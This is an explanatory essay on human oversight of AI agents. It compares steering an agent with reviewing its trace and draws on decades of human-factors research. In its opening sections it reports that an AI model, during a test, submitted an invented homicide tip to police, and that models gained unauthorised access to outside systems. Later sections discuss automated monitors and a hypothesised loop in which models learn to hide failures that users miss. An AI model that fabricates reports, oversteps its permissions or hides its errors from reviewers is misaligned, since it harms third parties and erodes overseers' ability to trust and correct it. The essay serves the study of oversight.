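# Can overseers who no longer steer each step still judge agent traces well?

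## From steering an agent to reading its trace

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and filling in web pages. People can oversee an agent by steering it, which means deciding or approving its individual steps while it works. They can also let it finish and then judge the trace, which is the record it leaves behind. The reviewer is the person who judges the trace, whether or not they also set the task. Since the 1970s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked whether pilots and plant operators can still judge a system well after they stop controlling it. The same question now arises for people who review agent traces.

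A case from 2026 gives some idea of how long a fault can go unnoticed in a trace. Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them, and one of the pages had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account at length, the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

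Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a little-known site that relies here on the Philadelphia television station 6abc. Neither Fortune nor Bot Mutiny reports whether a person or a program spotted it first. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", say in a statement carried by CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) that Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, and published its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the next day. The report lists submitting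 sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and rates the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal.

In this run, the form accepted the text, and no instruction literally ruled the step out. A fault like this, which gives no visible sign such as an alarm or a failed test, is called a silent defect. A reader who had compared the tip with the page on 19 July would have had a good chance of seeing the problem. The case is therefore evidence about traces that nobody reads in time, not about how well people judge traces when they read them.

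A company of this size cannot have people read every trace. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts (another word for traces), found three incidents. It missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated filter cut these to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding any other case as serious. Machines therefore already do much of the after-the-fact review, the judging of a trace or output once the work is finished. People still read traces that a machine has flagged and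 the traces of agents they set to work themselves, and the human-factors research is relevant to those readers.

### What a trace contains

A coding agent's trace contains the user's messages, the agent's prose (its reasoning and summaries), its tool calls, and the results the tools return. These parts are not equally trustworthy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. When they left in the prose and the tool results, the checker was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A human reviewer usually sees the whole trace, including the agent's persuasive prose.

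In an invented example, a developer at an online shop asks an agent to give 10% off to every customer who has spent at least €500 in the past twelve months. The trace runs as follows.

1. The agent lists the files that define the shop's database tables. The output includes `customers`, `orders` and `refunds`.
2. It opens the file for `orders` and finds a column named `total`.
3. It writes in its reasoning that `total` is what the customer finally paid, after any refund.
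4. It writes a function that adds up `total` over a customer's past twelve months.
5. It changes the checkout code to take 10% off when that sum is over €500.
6. It writes six tests, with made-up customers who have spent various amounts.
7. It runs the six tests. One fails, because a customer at exactly €500 gets no discount.
8. It corrects "over €500" to "at least €500".
9. It runs the shop's whole test suite. All 214 tests pass.
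10. It writes a summary: loyalty discount added, one edge case fixed, all tests passing.

The mistake is in step 3. The shop records refunds in a separate table and never changes the order total. A customer who buys €900 of clothes and returns €600 worth has spent €300 but still gets the discount. The tests pass because none of the customers in them has returned anything. Once the code is live, the mistake triggers no alert either, and the shop earns a little less than it should.

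The trace contains all the evidence, though. The output of step 1 includes the word `refunds`, and the agent states the wrong assumption plainly in step 3. Steps 7 and 8, in which the agent catches and repairs a real error, may mislead a reader because they make the run look careful, which in a way it was.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Suppose first that the developer approves each step. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so the developer would see six prompts, for steps 4 to 9. There would be no prompt at step 3, where the agent only makes an assumption. The developer would first see the mistake at step 4, in a harmless-looking line of code that adds up `total`, and would have to think of refunds while reviewing that line.

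A developer who watches live reads along as the agent runs and can interrupt it. Because the agent sets the pace, step 3 is on the screen for perhaps a few seconds, and the developer has to notice the problem before the next few steps push it out of view.

Reviewing a trace after the run removes the time pressure. The reviewer can read the ten steps in any order and stop at step 3 to open the `refunds` table, or read only the summary. Either way, the reviewer made no decisions during the run and has no memory of it to draw on. Review can also come too late to prevent an action's consequences. The shop can still hold back a faulty discount after reading the trace, but a tip to the police has already been sent.

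Claude Code users have been moving from approving each step towards letting the agent run on its own. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, describes "a steady accumulation of trust". The Decoder, reporting on the same study, says new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rises to over 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary. Most stretches of work remained short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

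These figures do not show that experienced users stopped paying attention. Their rate of interrupting the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%, which suggests that some of them switched from approving actions to watching the agent. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so part of the move away from it may, as the study points out, come from people setting up the tool the way they prefer.

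Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the company's individual and team plans would run in "auto mode", in which an automated check examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look risky. In October the company extended this default to most of its Claude apps. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the prompts or told the tool to stop showing them for shell commands. At Nuro, a customer named in the announcement, research agents work overnight and return finished code changes for engineers to review by morning. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

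Users approved 97% of the remaining prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier engineering post. That rate is hard to interpret by itself, because approving nearly all commands is correct if nearly all are harmless. Users are also able to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work.

To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic used a planted fault, which is a known error that an experimenter inserts into material under review to see whether the reviewer finds it. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a detection rate (the share of faults that a reviewer finds) of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 89% of the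 same commands, including 800 that the testers let through. The testers caught 6 that auto mode missed.

The exact figure is open to doubt because the testers worked in a mock environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces human approval. Developers working on their own code may well do better. But testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they met it after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes do not easily explain this difference, since the stakes were equally low throughout. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, but the drop is large.

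This evidence suggests that many people who nominally steer an agent click through its steps without weighing each one. Someone who moves from that to reading traces may therefore give up less than it seems. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### The concepts researchers use

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on in a system. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divided it into three levels, which most later work has adopted. Level 1 is perceiving what is happening, level 2 is understanding what it means, and level 3 is anticipating what comes next. In the shop example, a reviewer at level 1 notices the `refunds` table. At level 2, the reviewer realises that `total` therefore leaves refunds out, and at level 3, that people who return most of what they buy will get the discount. Endsley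 was thinking of pilots and others who deal with systems that keep changing. A finished trace no longer changes, so for its reviewer level 3 means anticipating what the work will do once it is in use.

Moving from one level to the next depends heavily on a mental model, a person's working understanding of how a system behaves and what is normal for it. The developer who built the checkout knows where refunds go, but a new colleague might study step 1 for a long time and see only a list of table names.

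When automation takes control away from people, they can become worse at detecting faults and slower to recover from them. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation creates it by leaving people the hardest parts of the job. Findings about missed faults apply more directly to trace review than findings about slow recovery, because the reviewer of a finished trace has nothing to take over, whereas a pilot who notices a failure has to take over the aircraft within seconds.

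The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, including gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A tool that suggests how to finish a line of code has a low degree of automation, because the programmer still decides whether to use the suggestion. The shop agent did everything from finding the tables to changing the checkout. An overseer can therefore be more or less out of the loop, and experiments that compare only full control with pure watching leave out most of the range.

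Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. A person who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may be acting sensibly, so a 97% approval rate does not establish complacency. Testing the person with a planted fault can provide some evidence of it.

Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves relative to other evidence. A complacent reviewer might never open the shop agent's trace, while one with automation bias might open it, notice the `refunds` table, read the agent's statement that `total` already accounts for refunds, and accept it without checking. A reviewer can also show this bias by trusting the absence of a warning, as when someone sees 214 passing tests and concludes that there is nothing left to look for. Complacency and automation bias often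 occur together, and it is seldom possible to tell from a missed fault alone which was responsible.

### Losses on different time scales

A reviewer who approves the faulty discount may do so for quite different reasons, and these build up at different speeds.

When overseers stop steering, the first thing they lose is knowledge of the current run, and they lose it within minutes. A developer who goes to lunch while the agent works comes back without knowing what it did or why. Reading the trace is an obvious remedy, because it contains most of what the developer missed. Experiments are needed to test whether this lets a reviewer judge the run as well as someone who followed it.

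Reviewers check less after seeing many clean traces. After forty of them, a reviewer skims the forty-first and misses the refund error, which they could still find if they looked. Anthropic's testers suggest that this can start within a single session, though in ordinary work it probably develops over days or weeks of good runs. The growth in fully automatic approval among experienced users fits this account, but it also fits users having correctly learned what the agent can handle. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how often the agent errs and what share of the errors users catch, and approval rates don't measure either.

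Skill fade, the decline of an ability through lack of practice, takes months or years. A developer who has left the checkout code to agents for two years may have forgotten that refunds have their own table. If so, the developer can read all ten steps slowly and carefully and still see nothing wrong with step 3. More time with the trace or a reminder to be careful would not help much. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect this loss, so researchers have to follow people for months or compare those who kept practising with those who stopped.

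## Four answers and the questions that divide them

Most people who study automation accept that overseers can lose track of a system, check it less and forget how to do the work themselves. They disagree about how much this happens to competent people who read traces, and what to do about it. Some expect judgement to erode whenever people step back from a task. Sceptics reply that the erosion shows up mainly in laboratory experiments with novices. Others blame the way systems present their activity, and many AI developers would rather have machines do most of the checking and leave the exceptions to people. Some people hold more than one of these positions.

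### Stepping back erodes judgement

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators usually have to watch the automatic controls and take over when the controls fail, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

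Part of Bainbridge's argument is about knowledge. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who only watches misses both kinds of practice, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because the operator has no practical experience to connect it to. The first people to monitor an automated plant may do well because they used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that they were relying on skills that later operators would never acquire. Developers who learned to program before agents existed may now be in a similar position.

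Operators also keep a mental picture of what the plant is currently doing, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly does not have this picture.

After about half an hour, people can no longer keep watching a source where hardly anything happens. They therefore need an alarm, and somebody then has to notice when it breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person does, so a person cannot check those decisions one by one in real time. The operator can only judge whether they seem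 acceptable overall, and may have little basis for doing so. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", Bainbridge wrote. She added that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

Only some of this applies to traces. Unlike a plant, a finished trace does not change while someone examines it, and the half-hour limit applies more to watching than to reading. Her point about knowledge applies almost unchanged, because someone who only reviews traces gets little more practice at the work than someone who only watches a plant.

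In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

1. Nobody can list an agent's possible errors in advance, and people do not reliably catch them from the output alone. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's steps, preferably as it takes them.
2. Judging the steps takes knowledge of the task, sustained attention and slow, deliberate reasoning.
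3. Agents produce more material than a person can follow, and long runs of routine approvals encourage quick, habitual ones.
4. Prolonged use of automation weakens the abilities that oversight requires.
5. The way companies now build and deploy agents therefore wears down the people they count on to catch errors.

Mitchell and colleagues still want people to oversee agents, and they want developers and employers to support them, for instance with enforced breaks and regular work without AI.

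The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the evidence they cite for it is mixed. It includes research on AI use and critical thinking, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Little of this measures whether people who oversee agents get worse at it, and someone who puts less effort into essays could still spot the refund error.

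They also describe a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human feedback, and often evaluate deployed agents by how users respond to them. Suppose a tired reviewer approves the shop agent's discount because its summary reads well. If that approval counts as a success in training, later models become a little more likely to write confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers measure approval but want correct work that somebody has examined. In a worse version, a model learns which failures users tend to miss and limits its failures to those.

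Mitchell and colleagues offer the loop as a possibility. They cite evidence for parts of it, such as users' preference for models that flatter them, but do not document a complete cycle. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and treat this as a further loss of human correction. But training on model feedback should also weaken the loop, because fewer careless human approvals would reach the training data.

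Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply assumes that progress in agents makes oversight harder. Progress may also make errors rarer, and then it matters whether people still catch the few that remain.

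Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. The three authors agree in part, but point out that an explanation only helps someone who can still judge it, that explanations can raise trust in wrong answers, and that no display makes up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer. The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make oversight obsolete. They answer that nobody has shown this, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on users' preferences is a poor way to achieve alignment if those users have stopped looking closely.

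If these arguments are right, people who only watch or review should find fewer faults than people who did the work, and the gap should grow over months. A fuller trace should help only a little, while regular hands-on practice should help more.

### Experts with time to read may lose little

The sceptical case combines a claim about who took part in the experiments with a claim about time pressure. It objects mainly to the experiments' reliance on students and simulators. In a typical experiment, students learn a simplified control task in a few hours, some get more automation than others, and the experimenter then makes the automation fail. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies of automation and found that with a higher degree of automation, people perform better while it works and worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller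 trees fall harder.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. They saw little sign of the trade-off in those four studies or in their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators. By then they had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control. They believe that complex plants differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks, so more data from simple tasks would not settle the matter. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported no trade-off among expert operators. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested for one.

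The claim about time pressure comes from Bainbridge. She ended her paper by remarking that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers" and that they do less well when hurried. The remark is closer to an aside than a finding, since her evidence was the ingenuity of the researchers whose proposals she had just reviewed. Still, it suggests a limit to her own argument. A person who stops steering each step mainly loses knowledge of what is happening now, and this loss matters most when there is no time to recover it. A trace supplies much of that knowledge, its reader sets the pace, and a professional already has the background that a student lacks. An experienced developer who reads a trace carefully should therefore judge the work about as well as one who steered the agent.

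Whether this is true matters because many developers already work this way. The developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents live and relied on checking the results afterwards.

Anthropic's usage study, which found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, also gives the sceptics some support. The study argues that overseers need to be able to step in when it matters, without approving every action. According to Claude's classification of the interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. A user must understand something about the run to do that. But interruptions don't measure the faults that users overlooked.

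The sceptics' case has a gap because Jamieson and Skraaning studied experts operating a simulated plant, which is a different task from reading the finished record of someone else's work. Even if they are right about today's experts, people may not remain experts after years of delegating. If the sceptics are right, professionals should show little or no loss in realistic work, and any loss should shrink when reviewers have a complete trace and enough time.

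### Poor displays hide the evidence

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman agreed that automation was leaving pilots out of the loop. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argued that the cause was missing feedback and that removing automation was not the only remedy. One of his examples is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could no longer compensate. The plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

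Norman imagined a captain who hands the controls to the first officer instead of to the autopilot. The captain is no longer flying the plane in either case, but a human colleague would probably have mentioned "correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have looked for the reason. Norman also described a commuter plane that crashed in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated in flight. The first officer did not realise, because this captain hardly ever answered callouts. The first officer was as badly informed as the crew of the 747, even though no automation was involved.

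Norman argued from these cases that people can judge a system only from the information that reaches them. Automatic equipment tends either to compensate for problems silently or to set off too many alarms for people to use. Human crews keep one another informed by talking, even when only one of them is flying. Designers can therefore keep people in the loop without giving them back the controls, as long as the equipment gives continual and suitable feedback.

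The feedback also has to get people's attention. The 747's autopilot moved the same control wheel that the pilots used, so in principle the crew could have seen that something was wrong. Likewise, the shop agent's trace contains evidence of the refund error, but a reader can easily miss it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, similarly complain that current traces are tediously long when they list every step and can hide errors when they summarise.

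Unlike Norman's autopilots, agents constantly comment on their work. The shop agent commented at step 3 and was wrong. The first officer's imagined remark is valuable because it expresses puzzlement about something that does not fit. An agent that has no doubt about `total` will not express any, so more commentary of the same kind would not have helped. A useful display would have to show the assumption beside the evidence against it.

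Bainbridge had already raised two doubts about displays. Operators will not watch even a good display if the automation almost never fails, and they may learn less about the plant from a display so clear that they can take it in without thinking. In a later essay, Norman came closer to her view, writing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors learn to be complacent.

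If presentation is the main problem, a better display of the same run should raise the same reviewers' detection rate, even without extra practice or a return to steering. Faster reading or greater confidence would not be enough to support this explanation.

### Machines check and people handle exceptions

Many developers see little point in making people better at reading everything. Agents produce too much for anyone to read, human attention fades with repetition, and an automated check applies the same standard to the thousandth action as to the first. These developers argue that people should set the rules and review only the few cases where a machine's confidence is low or the stakes are high.

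*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that took this approach. Three engineers, later seven, used agents to produce about a million lines of code in five months and wrote none of it by hand. Human checking became the bottleneck, so the team passed almost all code review to other agents. Engineers may review a change but do not have to, and agents turn to them only when a decision needs human judgement.

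Anthropic makes a similar case for the auto mode described earlier. When the automated check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Those with manual approval contained serious unintended harm more than twice as often as those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Many users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

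In finance, where trading agents run continuously, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes an auditing agent that sorts through the records, reconstructs what happened and drafts findings for a person to approve. The auditor can read the records but not alter them. It also runs on a different family of models from the agent it audits, because two copies of the same model may miss the same problems.

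*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines machine checking with better presentation. Its monitor picks out an agent's consequential decisions and the evidence for them, and leaves the user to judge. Some test cases are code changes that break documented behaviour while every existing test still passes, much like the refund error. The method helped most of the models tested to find consequential decisions and the relevant evidence, but these scores don't measure whether people then judge the decisions correctly.

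Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reply that the work of verification "does not vanish. It moves." They describe a reduced-supervision paradox, in which an agent is more useful the less people watch it, but more then depends on whatever replaces their supervision. Before the run, someone has to decide what the agent may do and where it must stop for confirmation. During the run, the system has to keep evidence and allow interruption. Afterwards, someone has to check the result, repair any damage and deal with complaints. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary can hide the decisive step, and that the same system may do the work, explain it and check it.

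Shi and DiFranzo support this with an audit of 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 its traces or monitoring. Only 6 clearly explained where a checkpoint came, 4 whether the checker was independent, 2 how to undo a mistake and 1 how an affected person could challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did most of the coding. The audit also covers only public descriptions, and the systems may have controls that those leave out. Still, the counts show how a company can keep excellent traces that other people have no way to use. The Philadelphia police never asked for the agent's tip, could not see its trace, and learned where the tip came from only when Anthropic told them.

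Lopopolo gives an example of work moving. The team at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code. It then wrote its standards into automated rules, and its engineers now spend their time on those rules, on documentation and on deciding what counts as acceptable. That is still verification, but a rule written once can check thousands of changes, so the total effort may have fallen a great deal. Shi and DiFranzo did not measure effort, so their reply shows that people are still needed, but not how many or for how long.

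A machine reviewer also raises again Bainbridge's question of who notices when an alarm is broken. OpenAI runs an automatic reviewer on every code change proposed inside the company, and says it deliberately let the tool miss a few more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. This is a sensible choice, but someone who reads only the tool's warnings will never find out what it misses. Bainbridge would add that taking away the easy cases makes the difficult ones harder, because the person who handles them gets little practice on routine work.

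Advocates of machine checking should expect a person working with a machine to find more faults per hour than a person reading whole traces alone. They also need that person to judge well the cases the machine refers for review.

### Where the answers part

Experiments can decide between these positions on six questions.

1. Do people who control a system detect its faults better than people who watch it? The erosion argument predicts that they do. If watchers do equally well, stepping back cannot explain much of what people miss in the short run.
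2. Do experts show the loss in realistic work? If they do, the sceptics lose their main argument. If they do not, warnings drawn from student experiments may not apply to senior developers.
3. Can a record make up for not having been in control? A reviewer with a complete trace and plenty of time might match someone who steered the run, or might still miss things that only involvement teaches.
4. Do better displays raise the detection rate? Norman's argument requires this to happen with the reviewer's skill and the underlying run held constant.
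5. Does skill fade over months of delegation? The sceptics could be right about this year's reviewers and wrong about the same people two years later. Machine checking would suffer as well, because people would get worse at the exceptions.
6. Does practice preserve the skill, and how much does it take? A few hours a month would be a modest price for keeping good reviewers. If it takes something close to doing the job by hand, most of what people gain by delegating is gone.

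## Do people who control a system detect faults better than people who watch it?

Experimenters have compared controlling a system with watching it since the 1960s, with mixed results. In simple tracking tasks, people usually notice a fault sooner when they are controlling the system. In a simulated landing, however, professional pilots noticed faults sooner on the part of the flight that the autopilot was handling. These results conflict less than they seem to, because control appears to help only under certain conditions. A developer who approves an agent's steps probably doesn't meet those conditions.

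### Where controlling helped

In 1969 the engineer Laurence Young reported an experiment in which people had to detect sudden changes in how a system responded to its controls. Some operated the system, and others watched the display while someone else operated it. The watchers took two to five times as long to detect the changes, according to *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977). Wickens and Kessel ran their own comparison with five people, who noticed changes faster but slightly less accurately when they controlled a cursor on a screen than when they watched an autopilot control it.

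This design may understate the value of control, because someone who learns how a system behaves by controlling it can use that knowledge later while watching. *The Internal Model* (Kessel and Wickens, 1978) reported an experiment that avoided this problem by giving the two roles to different people.

Eighteen male students took part. The task was to keep a cursor on a target that drifted across a small screen along a partly predictable path. Students in control moved the cursor with a joystick while random disturbances pushed it off course. For those watching, a simulated autopilot moved the cursor, with a delay and a little noise to make it resemble a human operator. About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded. Normally the joystick controlled a mix of the cursor's speed and acceleration. After the change it controlled almost nothing but acceleration,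 so the cursor was slow to start and hard to stop. The computer made the change only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise a visible jump would have revealed it. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change, and the computer counted it as missed if they hadn't responded within six seconds.

Each student came on six days. The first day in each role was for training, and Kessel and Wickens measured detection on the next two.

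| Group | Days 1 to 3 | Days 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Control first | Controlled | Watched |
| Watch first | Watched | Controlled |
| Watch throughout | Watched | Watched |

This arrangement, known as a transfer design, allows several comparisons.

1. In the first half, nobody has practised the other role. Any difference between students who control and students who watch therefore comes from the role itself.
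2. In the second half, the control-first group watches. If controlling teaches something that is still useful without the stick, these students should do better than people who are watching for the first time.
3. The control-first group has also spent three more days in the laboratory than a first-time watcher. If familiarity explained its lead, the group that watched throughout should improve in the second half too.
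4. The watch-first group shows whether watching prepares people to detect faults once they take control.

Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and speed into one score. They measured accuracy on a scale that accounts for false alarms, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They multiplied this by ten and subtracted the detection time in seconds, so someone who guesses after five seconds scores 0 and someone who is always right immediately scores 10. Students in control were faster and more accurate than watchers, and the gap in the combined score was about five times as large as in the 1977 experiment. The watchers did about as well as in 1977, so nearly all of the increase came from better detection by those in control. Kessel and Wickens suggested that the people who had switched roles in 1977 relied too much on what they saw, which was all they had as watchers, and neglected what they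 felt in the stick.

Skill carried over in one direction, from controlling to watching. Students who had controlled the cursor were better at watching it than first-time watchers were, while the group that watched throughout gained nothing from its first three days. Students who moved from watching to controlling had an advantage on their first measured day but lost it on the second. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in their journal article on the experiment, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, add that watchers with manual experience relied on different perceptual cues from watchers without it, apparently because using the stick had changed what they looked for on the screen.

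Each group had six students, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. The significance test for the carry-over also compares former controllers with first-time watchers, and uses the group that watched throughout only to rule out familiarity as an explanation. But the design is good, and it separates two benefits of control that are easy to confuse. Former controllers kept some knowledge when they switched to watching, but they still did worse than the students who were in control at the time, so part of the benefit depended on being in control.

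Kessel and Wickens gave three reasons why control should help. People in control know what they did to the system, so they can form a more consistent mental model of how it responds. They can test a suspicion by moving the stick and watching the response. They also feel their own corrections, whereas a watcher only sees the screen.

The last of these matters most when a person adapts to a fault. A skilled operator may compensate so well that the cursor stays on target and the screen looks normal. The remaining evidence is the change in how the operator's hand moves. Norman's 747 autopilot also hid a fault by compensating for it, but the crew had to notice the autopilot's corrections rather than their own.

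Later work weakened this explanation. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research, describes an experiment in which Kessel and Wickens removed the joystick's resistance. They expected participants to get worse at detecting failures, but they did not. Participants could still sense the position and movement of their hands, so feel may still play a role. There is therefore stronger evidence that controlling a system helps people detect faults than there is for why it helps.

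### Where watching helped

Ephrath and Curry (1977) got the opposite result in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*. They had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no view of the ground. The autopilot controlled both axes (sideways and vertical), either one alone, or neither. The wind ranged from calm to a tailwind with gusts of 30 knots. On some approaches, a fault in one axis slowly took the aircraft off its path.

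Pilots detected a fault significantly faster on an axis the autopilot was flying than on one they were flying themselves. Gawron adds that the only faults they missed were on axes they were flying by hand.

Ephrath and Curry separated the influence of the pilot's role from that of workload and concluded that role mattered most for detecting faults, even apart from how busy it kept the pilot. Workload was highest when pilots were actively flying and lowest when they only monitored, and Ephrath had earlier attributed much of the difference in detection to workload.

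The kind of fault probably mattered as well. Kessel and Wickens changed how the system responded to its controls, which a person in control is well placed to feel. Ephrath and Curry's faults pushed the aircraft off course, and a pilot who is constantly correcting for gusts can easily mistake that drift for wind. Wickens and Kessel pointed out in 1977 that the watchers also had an advantage, because the autopilot in Ephrath and Curry's experiment did not adapt to the faults. It let the aircraft drift, which the watchers could see on their instruments. If it had compensated, as the 747's autopilot did, the watchers might have detected faults less well than the pilots who were flying.

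Detecting a fault seems to depend heavily on visible symptoms. In a 1968 experiment, Donald Vreuls and colleagues introduced autopilot failures into simulated approaches flown by airline pilots. According to Gawron, the pilots missed 5 of 216 failures that made the aircraft slowly roll or pitch away, but 39 of 216 in which the autopilot just stopped working. In calm conditions, a dead autopilot is close to a silent defect because the flight looks normal for a while.

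### Useful cues and spare attention

In 1981 the engineer William Rouse proposed a way to reconcile these findings. He conjectured, as quoted by Gawron, that controlling a system helps a person find faults if the work of controlling provides cues that directly help to detect the fault and leaves the person enough attention to use them; otherwise, it only adds to the person's workload.

The tracking experiments meet both conditions, because the stick provides a useful cue and following one target is not very demanding. Landing by hand in gusts with no visibility probably meets neither. Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, describes a more detailed model by Curry and Ephrath that is consistent with this. It predicts that watchers will detect faults faster than pilots at the controls when flying takes up much of the pilot's attention,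 when the pilot adapts slowly to the fault, or when the fault's effects are hard to tell from ordinary disturbance.

Rouse devised the conjecture after conflicting results had been published, so its fit to them is only weak support. A recent experiment offers a better check, although its researchers did not design it as one. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) put 20 licensed pilots, nearly all of them airline captains or first officers, in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. They told the pilots that they were there to judge the simulation's realism. Each pilot faced two slowly developing problems: an engine that gradually lost power, and ice that made the aircraft pitch slowly upwards. The pilots met these once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, with other scenarios in between to disguise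 the repetition.

The problems differed in a way that matters for Rouse's first condition. The engine failure showed on a gauge, so pilots did not need to be flying to see it. They took about 20 seconds to notice it on autopilot and about 21 seconds by hand. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots noticed the gauge first. When flying by hand, 13 first noticed the aircraft pulling to one side and 7 first noticed the gauge. Control gave the pilots one source of evidence and watching left them free to use another, and they noticed this failure about equally fast either way.

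No instrument showed the ice. Pilots detected it in 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Late detections differed more clearly, with eight pilots noticing nothing until the aircraft began to stall when on autopilot, compared with two when flying by hand. This is roughly what Rouse would predict, since control should help more when it is the main source of evidence.

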